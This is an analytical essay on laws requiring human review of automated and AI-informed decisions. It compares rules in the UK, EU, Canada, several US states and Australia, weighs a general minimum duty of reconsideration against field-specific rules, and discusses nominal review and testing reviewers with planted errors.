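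Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, reports that under the draft, reviewers should understand a system's logic, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because designers finish their work before there is a decision to influence. Some decisions, such as freezing a bank account, affect some customers much more than others. The ICO encourages organisations to offer the safeguards to all customers unless they can confidently tell which ones a decision will seriously affect.

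The draft excludes systems that merely apply rules people have already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. That is sensible for a shop's card reader, but the exclusion could be too broad. Robodebt used a fixed formula that averaged people's annual income across the year, which might also be described as applying a rule, even though the debts were significant to the people who received them.

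What triggers the safeguards matters even more than these details. The ICO cites 2024 figures showing that 55 per cent of AI applications at UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of those were fully autonomous. Some of the others may have had a person present without *meaningful* involvement, so the law could cover considerably more than 2 per cent. Even so, a bank that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to describe its system as advisory.

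### Oversight that increases with risk

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems rather than to particular decisions. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which few laws mention. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

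Neither article entitles an affected person to have their own case reviewed. A bank that uses a high-risk credit-scoring system could assign a capable employee to watch its results and intervene when something looks wrong. The woman refused a car loan would still have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR to have a person look at her application. The AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, which might help her argue her case.

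The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. Its drafters thus treated a bank's decision on a loan application differently from the same bank's fraud check on a payment at the till, which fits how the two decisions differ.

The strictest human check in the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Users of such a system may act on a match only if at least two competent, trained people have separately verified it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

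Suppose a system produces 100 matches, of which 80 are right, and an officer confirms 95 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. With one officer, the police act on 76 right matches and six wrong ones. If a second, equally accurate officer must also confirm each match independently, they act on about 72 right matches and two wrong ones. The second check prevents about four wrongful stops and loses about four correct identifications.

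That is worthwhile if stopping an innocent person is much worse than missing a suspect. In breast screening the same rule could do harm, because requiring two radiologists to agree before they recall a woman would miss more cancers. In the police example, the benefit also depends heavily on the officers checking "separately", because an officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match is more likely to agree.

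EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can be especially serious for the person concerned.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved an amendment that postpones them (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

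### Canada's impact levels

Canada bases its requirement for human review on the decision's likely effects. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) is an internal policy that binds federal departments but not businesses. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, where the effects are slight and easy to reverse, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

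The immigration department put its system for sorting visitor visa applications at Level II. The software can find routine applicants eligible without an officer, which avoids delaying easy approvals, but only an officer can refuse an application. The department chose this arrangement even though Level II didn't require it.

Near the boundary between Levels II and III, a department's precautions can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. The requirement applies from Level III, which starts just above 50 per cent. A department that has done enough to reduce the risks, for instance by testing its data for bias and offering a way to appeal, can take 15 per cent off its score. A system with a score of 55 would then drop to about 47, which is Level II. The precautions may well make mistakes rarer, but when one still happens, the harm to the applicant is as serious and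 as hard to reverse as before.

### Rules for work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It combines several arrangements that other laws use separately. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of these and some other significant decisions, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

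The Directive requires a prior human decision only when a worker stands to lose an income, so software can still offer a driver the next ride without anyone's approval. This is much closer to several forms of human review than to a single one. The Directive also protects the staff who oversee the systems from dismissal or discipline for overriding them, which might have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

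Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a social media platform may remove a user's post first and hear her complaint later, but under the Platform Work Directive, a delivery app must have a person decide before it suspends her account. The difference can reasonably be defended, since a harmful post can spread within minutes. But the Directive makes no exception for suspected fraud, where speed may matter just as much.

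OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) describes how similar software has spread well beyond platforms. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that the Directive, the AI Act and the GDPR leave gaps in conventional employment. They want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review and keep employers responsible for software they buy. The commissioner in charge hoped for a proposal in early December 2026.

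Aloisi and De Stefano also note that a system can comply with data protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets. If a warehouse requires 300 parcels an hour and correctly records that a worker packed 280, someone reviewing her warning may find nothing wrong. Her objection is to the target, which she and her colleagues would have to challenge through collective bargaining. They want bargaining to cover the introduction and design of these systems, since telling workers about one shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

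California also legislated for particular employment decisions. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which concerns automated systems in discipline and dismissal. Ordinary California statutes signed in September take effect no earlier than the following January. A predecessor, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relied primarily on software, a human reviewer would also have had to consider other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the employee's work. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad.

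SB 7's second requirement dealt with what the reviewer sees, which most laws leave open. A manager who looks only at a productivity score can do little except agree with it, but one who must also look at the work may discover that the employee spent the week training two new colleagues.

### When a person took part but the system still mattered

Two other American schemes differ in how they treat decisions that people and software make together. California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions in fields such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Their duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. Like Article 22, the rules concern decisions without real human involvement, but they define that involvement more precisely. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information,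 and have the authority to change the decision.

A business that uses such a system must generally either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider relevant evidence from the applicant and can overturn the result. A lender would probably prefer appeals, because it would have to run a second, manual process for everyone who opted out. An employer may be able to avoid offering either option in hiring if the system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Employers then don't have to reconsider hundreds of rejections for one vacancy, but applicants have no reviewer to appeal to.

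Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on the same day and also covers several fields, including employment, housing and lending. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. Suppose a letting agent reads every application carefully but never accepts anyone the software scores below 50. Under Article 22, the landlord could argue that the agent was meaningfully involved. That argument would not be enough in Colorado, because the test there is how much the score affected the outcome.

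Influence is hard to prove. A score can't have influenced an agent who looked at it only after making up his mind, but an agent who glanced at it beforehand may not know whether it did. The applicant is even less likely to know. Rules of November 2026 add a presumption, which settles a legal question unless someone proves otherwise. Who bears the burden of proof can matter a great deal when the only evidence is the agent's memory.

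A person who receives an adverse decision can seek human review. Colorado's earlier AI law, SB 24-205 of 2024, also provided for this, but only where it was technically feasible and an appeal was in the person's interest. An appeal might not be if, for example, delay could endanger someone's life. The legislature postponed that law before it took effect and then replaced it. Its exceptions are still informative because the drafters evidently saw that a right to review could not work the same way for a job application as for urgent medical treatment.

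### Australia since 2021

Australia has so far moved mostly towards disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make certain decisions, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. The duty applies if a decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It covers programs that advise on decisions as well as those that make them, much like the Australian Human Rights Commission's definition of AI-informed decisions.

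The Commission wanted businesses to notify the person affected, but a privacy policy describes only in general terms the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. The woman who was refused a car loan could learn from the policy that the lender uses software for credit decisions, but she might not learn what happened in her own case. She also has no right to have someone review the decision. Many businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less don't have to comply with the Privacy Act.

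In September 2024 the government proposed a broader duty through mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including human control or intervention and a way for affected people to challenge outcomes. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it chose to build on existing laws instead.

The royal commission into Robodebt recommended legislation on automation in government services, with a clear path to review. The government began consulting in late 2024 and announced a framework in July 2026. In August it released an exposure draft of a privacy bill, a version for public comment before legislation is introduced. In September a member of parliament introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill as a private member's bill, a type that seldom passes without government support. More than five years after the Commission's report, Australians have no general legal right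 to human review of a business's AI-informed decision.

### What legislators fix and what they leave open

Every requirement in the table specifies what triggers human review, but the triggers vary widely. Legislators have based them on the absence of a person from the decision, the risk of the system, the likely harm or the kind of decision. Most of the requirements also specify, at least roughly, when review happens, and several require the reviewer to have competence and authority.

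Existing laws rarely set the test a reviewer must apply. Only the rule on biometric matches and the review right for platform workers come close, and both set fairly narrow questions for the reviewer. Under other laws, a reviewer may not know whether to look for a mistake or decide the case afresh, a choice that mattered to the loan applicant who had been in hospital. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since other law may supply the test. For example, a Canadian official who decides on a benefit applies the legislation for that benefit.

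None of the eight laws sets a minimum review time for each case or requires evidence that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Words such as "meaningful" and "competence" give a regulator grounds to object to reviews lasting 1.2 seconds, but the organisation decides how many reviewers to hire.

Requirements that cover more decisions tend to specify less about the review. Article 22 applies to nearly every field but leaves open what power the reviewer has and what test the reviewer applies, whereas the two-person rule is quite precise but covers only one use of AI. Eight requirements are too few to establish a general pattern in legislation, and Canada's directive is a partial counterexample because it is both narrow and vague about the review. But none of the eight prescribes one complete form of review for all significant AI-informed decisions.

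Legislators have made exceptions for secrecy, for delays that could endanger someone, and for cases where there is too much work to repeat. Much the same features caused problems when a single hypothetical rule had to cover card payments, job shortlists and medical scans.

### Politics as a rival explanation

These laws may differ because of who influenced them. If so, their variety is poor evidence that the decisions need different kinds of review. Such laws attract plenty of lobbying. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's loosening of its digital rules too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far. *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign website by GDPR-OMNIBUS, scores more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package by their effect on privacy. The Greens score +17 and the Socialists and Democrats +12. Campaigners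 chose the scoring, but it illustrates that members of different parties wanted different things from the same law.

Legal requirements for the same decision vary from place to place. An automated loan refusal needs a legal exception in France but usually doesn't in Britain. In California, the lender can offer either an opt-out or an appeal. In Australia, the new duty only requires the lender to include a description in its privacy policy. The borrower's situation is the same in each place, so the nature of the decision can't explain these differences. Politics and legal tradition probably explain many of them. The European rule, for example, descends from a French law of 1978.

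Differences within a single law are harder to explain by politics alone. The same EU institutions negotiated the whole AI Act, yet they required two people for a facial match and more flexible oversight for a credit score. They also treated fraud detection differently from lending. Canada's levels depend explicitly on how serious and reversible the effects are. The UK police rules replace review on request with automatic reconsideration when the person can't make a request. Each of these differences follows from a feature of the decision that would matter whoever had written the law.

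Interest groups can still use such differences as a pretext for exceptions. Police forces benefit from the exception to the two-person rule, though a false match is no less harmful when it leads to an arrest. Employers benefit from California's exceptions for hiring, which the number of applications or the strength of the employers' lobby could explain equally well. The text of a law seldom shows which argument persuaded legislators.

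The influence of politics is clearest in the protection of workers. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide whether to end a delivery rider's contract. It gives no equivalent guarantee to a warehouse employee dismissed because of a software-generated score, even though she may have as much to lose and her employer has as much time to review the case. The difference arose because platform workers' conditions became a political issue and led to an EU law of their own, which warehouse employees do not yet have.

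## Whether one general duty could still work

A general duty to offer human review would give a dismissed warehouse employee the same protection as a delivery rider, without a separate campaign for each group of workers. Even if the Australian Human Rights Commission's premises are all true and no single detailed procedure suits every decision, a legislature could still impose such a duty by leaving the procedure open, or by requiring so little that the duty does hardly any harm.

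### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule because it fixes in advance what drivers must do, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules take more work to write, since legislators have to work out the right answer for each situation in advance. Standards take less work to write but more to use, because people have to guess what a court will expect, or pay a lawyer to guess, and the court then has to work out the answer. So a rule makes sense when similar situations arise very often, and a standard when they are rare or differ a lot.

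Suppose it costs $2 million to work out a good rule for one kind of decision. If a standard would add an average of 10 cents per decision in advice and disputes, the rule pays for itself after 20 million decisions. European platforms make that many moderation decisions in about a day. But a university that expels six students a year could spend an extra $1,000 on each case under a standard for more than 300 years before a rule became cheaper.

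AI-informed decisions vary greatly from one field to another, but organisations often automate a decision because they make it thousands of times. By Kaplow's reasoning, a legislature might write a standard for the whole range and rules for the most common kinds. The breadth and growth of these decisions are therefore reasons to make the general duty a standard rather than a rule, but not to abandon it.

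Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. People often complain that rules cover too much or too little, as when a speed limit applies to someone driving to hospital on an empty road. This is a complaint about simple rules, because a legislature willing to do the work could write a complicated rule with a different answer for every situation it can foresee. The "one specific form of review" that the Commission rejected is a very simple rule.

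### What employers made of "meaningful"

A standard such as "meaningful human review" can adapt to each case. It might require a radiologist to review a scan, or an official to telephone a benefit recipient. But somebody has to decide what "meaningful" requires, and the organisation that wants to save time usually decides first. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any human oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always defend it afterwards as the best available.

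In the UK, for example, the regulator (the ICO) had long told organisations that a person who merely rubber-stamps an automated decision doesn't count as meaningfully involved. Its *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers about the software they use to choose between job applicants.

Most of these employers thought the software only supported decisions that their managers made. Typically it scored each candidate, and a manager looked at the scores and picked people for the next stage. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting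 them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks the button to reject each candidate.

The employers volunteered to take part, and the ICO did not audit them. It also did not study outcomes, so nobody knows how many good candidates the managers missed. Still, employers had little reason to make their own review look worse than it was. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

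Because these employers thought a person was making the decisions, they hadn't set up the safeguards that the law requires for automated ones. The ICO's *Key findings* adds that most of their privacy notices were too vague to tell candidates how the software was used. That makes it harder for courts and regulators to work out what the standard requires, because they do so through cases, and a candidate who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to bring one.

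The ICO now lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The choice is clear, but the first option is no longer very flexible. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading them all would take 833 hours at five minutes each. At 30 seconds each it would take 83 hours, but the company can't be sure whether such a short review counts as meaningful involvement.

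The ICO considered guidance specifying how much human involvement is enough. In the draft impact assessment, ICO staff combined this with a wide review of technical and organisational measures, rated the package as hard to deliver, and chose a more modest update. That update will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that EU regulators have chosen automated hiring for joint enforcement in 2027.

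The standard has moved the hard choice from Parliament to employers, and then to a regulator that is gradually writing something closer to a rule. Under Kaplow's theory, that move towards a rule would make sense for a decision as common as rejecting a job application. But until the regulator finishes, rejected candidates bear much of the burden of the uncertainty.

### A low minimum beneath stricter rules

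A legislature could instead define a small duty precisely. If a person affected by an AI-informed decision objects, someone with authority to change the decision would have to consider the objection and reply with reasons. Stricter laws could add to this duty in particular fields.

The table applies this minimum to six of the earlier examples.

| Decision | What a request can achieve | What it can't do |
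|---|---|---|
| Blocked card payment | Unblock the card | Complete the purchase in time |
| Removed post | Restore it | Help users who never complain |
| Suspended welfare benefit | Restart it and pay the arrears | Undo an eviction |
| Job rejection | Put the applicant back on the shortlist | Reopen a post someone has filled |
| Scan the system cleared | Get a doctor to look again | Protect patients with no reason to ask |
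| Account closed over suspected money laundering | Let the bank consider new evidence | Tell the customer what the bank suspects |

Reconsideration alone is inadequate in most of these cases, but it rarely makes things worse. It doesn't keep the customer waiting at the till or hold up an urgent scan, as a rule that delays every decision would. It is also less likely than checking every decision to reduce accuracy, since contested decisions are more often wrong.

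The UK recruitment findings support this approach in two ways. First, many of the employers already had a procedure for contesting hiring decisions, which the ICO calls a good basis to build on. Second, the UK's safeguards currently depend on whether a manager's glance at an application was too brief. If the duty covered every AI-informed decision, a rejected candidate wouldn't have to show that first.

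The workload depends on how many people ask for a review. If 1 per cent of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants in the ICO's example asked, and each review took 20 minutes, the company would need 33 hours. If 20 per cent asked, it would need 660 hours, which is most of what reading every application would take. AI tools that write complaints in seconds could increase the number of requests. The minimum might therefore need limits on repeated or plainly unfounded requests, like those in the Digital Services Act.

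A more serious danger is that organisations and legislatures will treat the minimum as sufficient. Suppose the law requires at least five minutes of review for each of the three kinds of decision in the earlier model, which need 0, 10 and 50 minutes. If stricter rules give the second and third kinds the time they need, the only loss comes from the five wasted minutes on the first kind, and averages about 8. If everyone stops at five minutes, the average loss is about 692, which is better than with no review (867) but worse than with a uniform 20 minutes (467).

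Reconsideration on request does not suit every decision, since a patient whose tumour the system missed needs something else. The Commission's conclusion that no single form of review suits all decisions therefore holds. But its advice not to legislate for businesses doesn't follow from that conclusion, because a duty can be worth having even when it isn't enough. A minimum duty to reconsider on request would still need exceptions, such as when a reply would expose a police investigation.

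### The Commission's own general right

The Commission itself wanted nearly every AI-informed government decision to carry a right to merits review. Government decisions also vary widely, including those on visas, tax debts, disability support and veterans' pensions, and software may well be better than officials at some of the forecasting involved. If variety alone ruled out a general right, it would rule out the one the Commission wanted.

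One difference between officials and lenders is that legislation usually specifies what an official should consider. An Australian tribunal conducting merits review asks whether the official made the "correct or preferable" decision, and the relevant statute, such as one on pensions or visas, gives those words a meaning. A lender, however, can refuse a loan because it wants fewer car loans this year. Without a legal test for when someone deserves a loan, a tribunal would have to invent one or replace the lender's commercial judgement with its own.

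The other difference is that the tribunal already exists. Its members have different expertise, and it can decide a simple case on the papers and hold a hearing for a difficult one, so a single right can cover very different decisions. A legislature extending the same right to every business would have to create such a body or greatly enlarge an existing one.

These differences explain why the Commission didn't propose merits review of private decisions, but they don't justify having no review. A reviewer can use a lender's own criteria to find that it misread an applicant's income, without a public test of who deserves credit. Australia already has an outside body for the financial industry, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which handles complaints about banks and insurers. Its decisions generally bind the firm if the customer accepts them. It usually leaves a lender's view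 of credit risk alone, but can consider whether the lender handled the matter properly. A general duty for businesses could similarly separate mistakes from commercial judgement.

### Being owed a human decision

The arguments so far concern review as a way to get better decisions. Some people think they are owed a human decision even if it is less accurate. On this view, a significant decision about someone should come from a person who can understand what it means to her and be accountable to her for it. A machine can do neither, so letting it decide treats her as an object to be sorted. A defendant might reasonably want a jury even if a computer reached the right verdict slightly more often.

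In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers several grounds for a right to have the state's decisions made by a human, and concludes that none supports a general right. Huq avoids relying on "dignity" because the word is ambiguous. A 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices used it in five senses, including equality, liberty and personal integrity. Huq accepts that the constitutional right to a jury trial would probably stop a machine from deciding guilt, and that this may reflect a widely shared moral intuition, but doesn't think it settles the question.

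Huq also argues that purely machine-made decisions don't exist, because people choose the type of model and the data, and they keep the system running. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgement after the system has classified someone. Huq asks why the timing should matter, and suspects that without a good answer the right is something like an aesthetic preference.

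A fairly good answer, though, is that the designers of the lender's system could not have known that one applicant would miss four repayments because she was in hospital. Only someone who reviews her case afterwards can hear her explanation and judge it.

How much accuracy a general duty of human review would sacrifice depends on what dignity requires. If a hearing is enough, the loss can be small, since the system can still make the forecast. Requiring a person to make the decision can reduce accuracy much more, because even a fairly careful reviewer can overturn more of a very accurate system's correct decisions than its wrong ones. Some of the people who receive wrong decisions as a result might have preferred to let the system decide.

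Letting each person choose would avoid imposing that burden on people who don't want a human decision. It works best when the person who chooses also bears the risk, as when a patient wants a doctor's own diagnosis. In child protection, a parent's preference for a human decision could put the child at risk, so individual choice works badly there.

Dignity may also be a reason to use a machine. Huq notes that some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that people claiming welfare might feel less stigma with an impersonal system. The dignity argument for human decisions is strongest when the decision passes moral judgement on someone, as a criminal sentence does. Someone whose card payment fails would probably rather get a text message than deal with a person. So the argument supports a right to be heard on request much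 better than a human decision in every case.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. Statisticians call a forecast calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 20 in every 100 borrowers given a 20 per cent risk of default do default. Huq uses the term more broadly. At a minimum, a system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the detail for later work.

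This right would deal with faults that a reviewer looking at one file can't see, such as a recruitment tool that marks down women. But it would do less for someone a good system misjudges. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a person made the effort to investigate. A much better system might still have confused her with someone else.

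One person also cannot tell from her own case whether a system is well calibrated. A refused borrower never gets the chance to repay, and a single repaid loan would show very little anyway. A regulator with thousands of records would have to enforce the right for her. The regulator would need its own standard of good performance, because the industry's usual standard could be poor.

Huq thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little data, no sensible outcome to predict or an ethical judgement to make. These limits depend on what the technology can do, and Huq was writing before language models could discuss an ethical dilemma at length. But someone who thinks a person should pass a criminal sentence probably won't change her mind when the technology improves.

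### Sorting decisions by risk or by field

Legislators who reject a general duty can require more oversight as the risk rises. This directs effort to where mistakes do most harm, though it requires assessing each system and policing the boundaries between risk levels. But a risk level only indicates how much protection people need, and is of little use in deciding what kind. Emergency braking and recruitment can both be high-risk. Langer and colleagues point out that someone overseeing an autonomous vehicle may have to stay vigilant for long periods, while someone overseeing hiring may need training in ethical reasoning.

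Park (2023) makes a broader version of this criticism in *Heterogeneity of AI-Induced Societal Harms and the Failure of Omnibus AI Laws*. Drafts of the EU's AI Act and similar bills in the US and South Korea would have applied a single package of duties on safety, fairness, transparency and other values to very different systems. Park compares the danger to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which would have made the modern car useless by prescribing one specific form of human oversight. It required at least three people to accompany a self-propelled vehicle, one of them walking ahead with a red flag, and limited its speed to four miles an hour.

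Park also argues that duties can conflict. If a lender has to publish how its system weighs each factor, applicants may change whichever factors are easiest to change, and the score will predict repayment less well. Park would instead adapt existing laws to four types of AI, with safety rules for robots, anti-discrimination rules for systems that score people, liability rules for systems that generate content, and privacy rules for systems that recognise faces or speech.

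These categories work better for organizing harms than for organizing human review. Loan scoring, hiring and sentencing fall into the same category, although a reviewer would handle them quite differently. Newer systems can also belong to several categories, as when a language model reads job applications and ranks them. Park allows for this by applying the rules on discrimination whenever a generative model makes that sort of choice, which requires looking at the decision as well as the technology.

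Rules for each field do this directly. A law on hiring can take account of the number of applicants and the date the post will be filled, while one on benefits can keep payments going during a review. On Kaplow's reasoning, such rules are worth the expense of writing for decisions that organisations make very often. But legislators have to negotiate each law separately, and people in fields that don't yet have one, like the warehouse employee, get nothing. A low general minimum would give her some protection until legislators reach her field.

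### Review in name only

Critics of human review also argue that a token reviewer can be worse than none, because people who rely on the system think somebody is checking it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the phrase often reassures people without telling them what the person does or whether it makes any difference.

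Laws can encourage misleading claims about human involvement when they exempt systems that involve a person. Wilson and colleagues cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which would not have covered systems in which a person played a role. Their position paper doesn't measure how often organisations make misleading claims, but the recruitment findings fit its argument, even if the employers sincerely believed that their managers were deciding.

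An employer that wrongly believes a manager's glance counts as meaningful review may give candidates neither a proper reading of their applications nor the safeguards for automated decisions. When that happens, nominal review is worse than openly automating the decision.

This is also a reason to be cautious about surveys of oversight. The ICO cites research in which 84 per cent of British organisations using AI said they checked its output and 2 per cent reported no oversight. Most employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said they checked.

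### Asking agencies for evidence first

Green makes the same criticism of governments. Of the 41 policies in that survey, 23 were enacted or proposed laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment, including the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County. Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security, make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong.

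Green's alternative has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that any human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a person would not make it acceptable. The agency would then publish this justification and evidence, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

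This puts the burden on the organisation that wants to use the system, which also has the best access to the evidence. But some of that evidence is hard to get without using the system. The American trial of a child-protection score mentioned earlier could show a fall in injuries because social workers used the score for real families. Green's rule would need to allow limited trials, or agencies could never learn whether such a tool helps.

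Public approval can also lead to worse decisions. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which homes had defective water pipes. Huq reports that in 2018 the city gave it up under community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes much less often. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust their officials, but the change left more defective pipes in the ground for longer.

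Green designed the proposal for government agencies. A bank has no obvious public to approve its credit model, although it could submit the same evidence to a regulator. Even an excellent review before adoption won't help an applicant whose income the system misreads a year later.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

An organisation can gather evidence about its reviewers by planting mistakes in the cases they check and counting how many they catch. Airports already test security staff this way, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A lender could change the income in a few applications and see whether its analysts notice, as long as it removed the false figures before anyone acted on them.

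A useful test has to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will usually find between 30 and 70 per cent of 20 planted ones, which makes it hard to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. With 100 planted errors, the usual range narrows to between 40 and 60 per cent. The errors should also be rare, as they are in ordinary work. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching pictures for an object missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

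If 1 per cent of cases contain a planted error, a reviewer has to check 10,000 cases to encounter 100 errors. At two minutes each, that takes 50 working days. The reviewer would have done most of this work anyway, so the main drawback is the wait for a reliable result. The organisation must also pay another expert to check a sample of the overrides, to find out how often the reviewer overrides correct decisions.

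Planted errors work best when there is a right answer. An employer can swap two candidates' exam results and see whether the recruiter notices, but it can't easily plant an unfair judgement, because people disagree about what is fair. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions, which no decision can satisfy all at once. To test its appeals process, the employer could send in invented complaints and see whether anyone reads the attached evidence.

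Langer and colleagues suggest that organisations could start with a checklist and run a practical test only if the results are unclear. That would be cheaper for a small lender, though an inadequate review can easily pass a checklist. In recruitment, managers were already trained to review every score, so an auditor who checked only the training would have passed the review.
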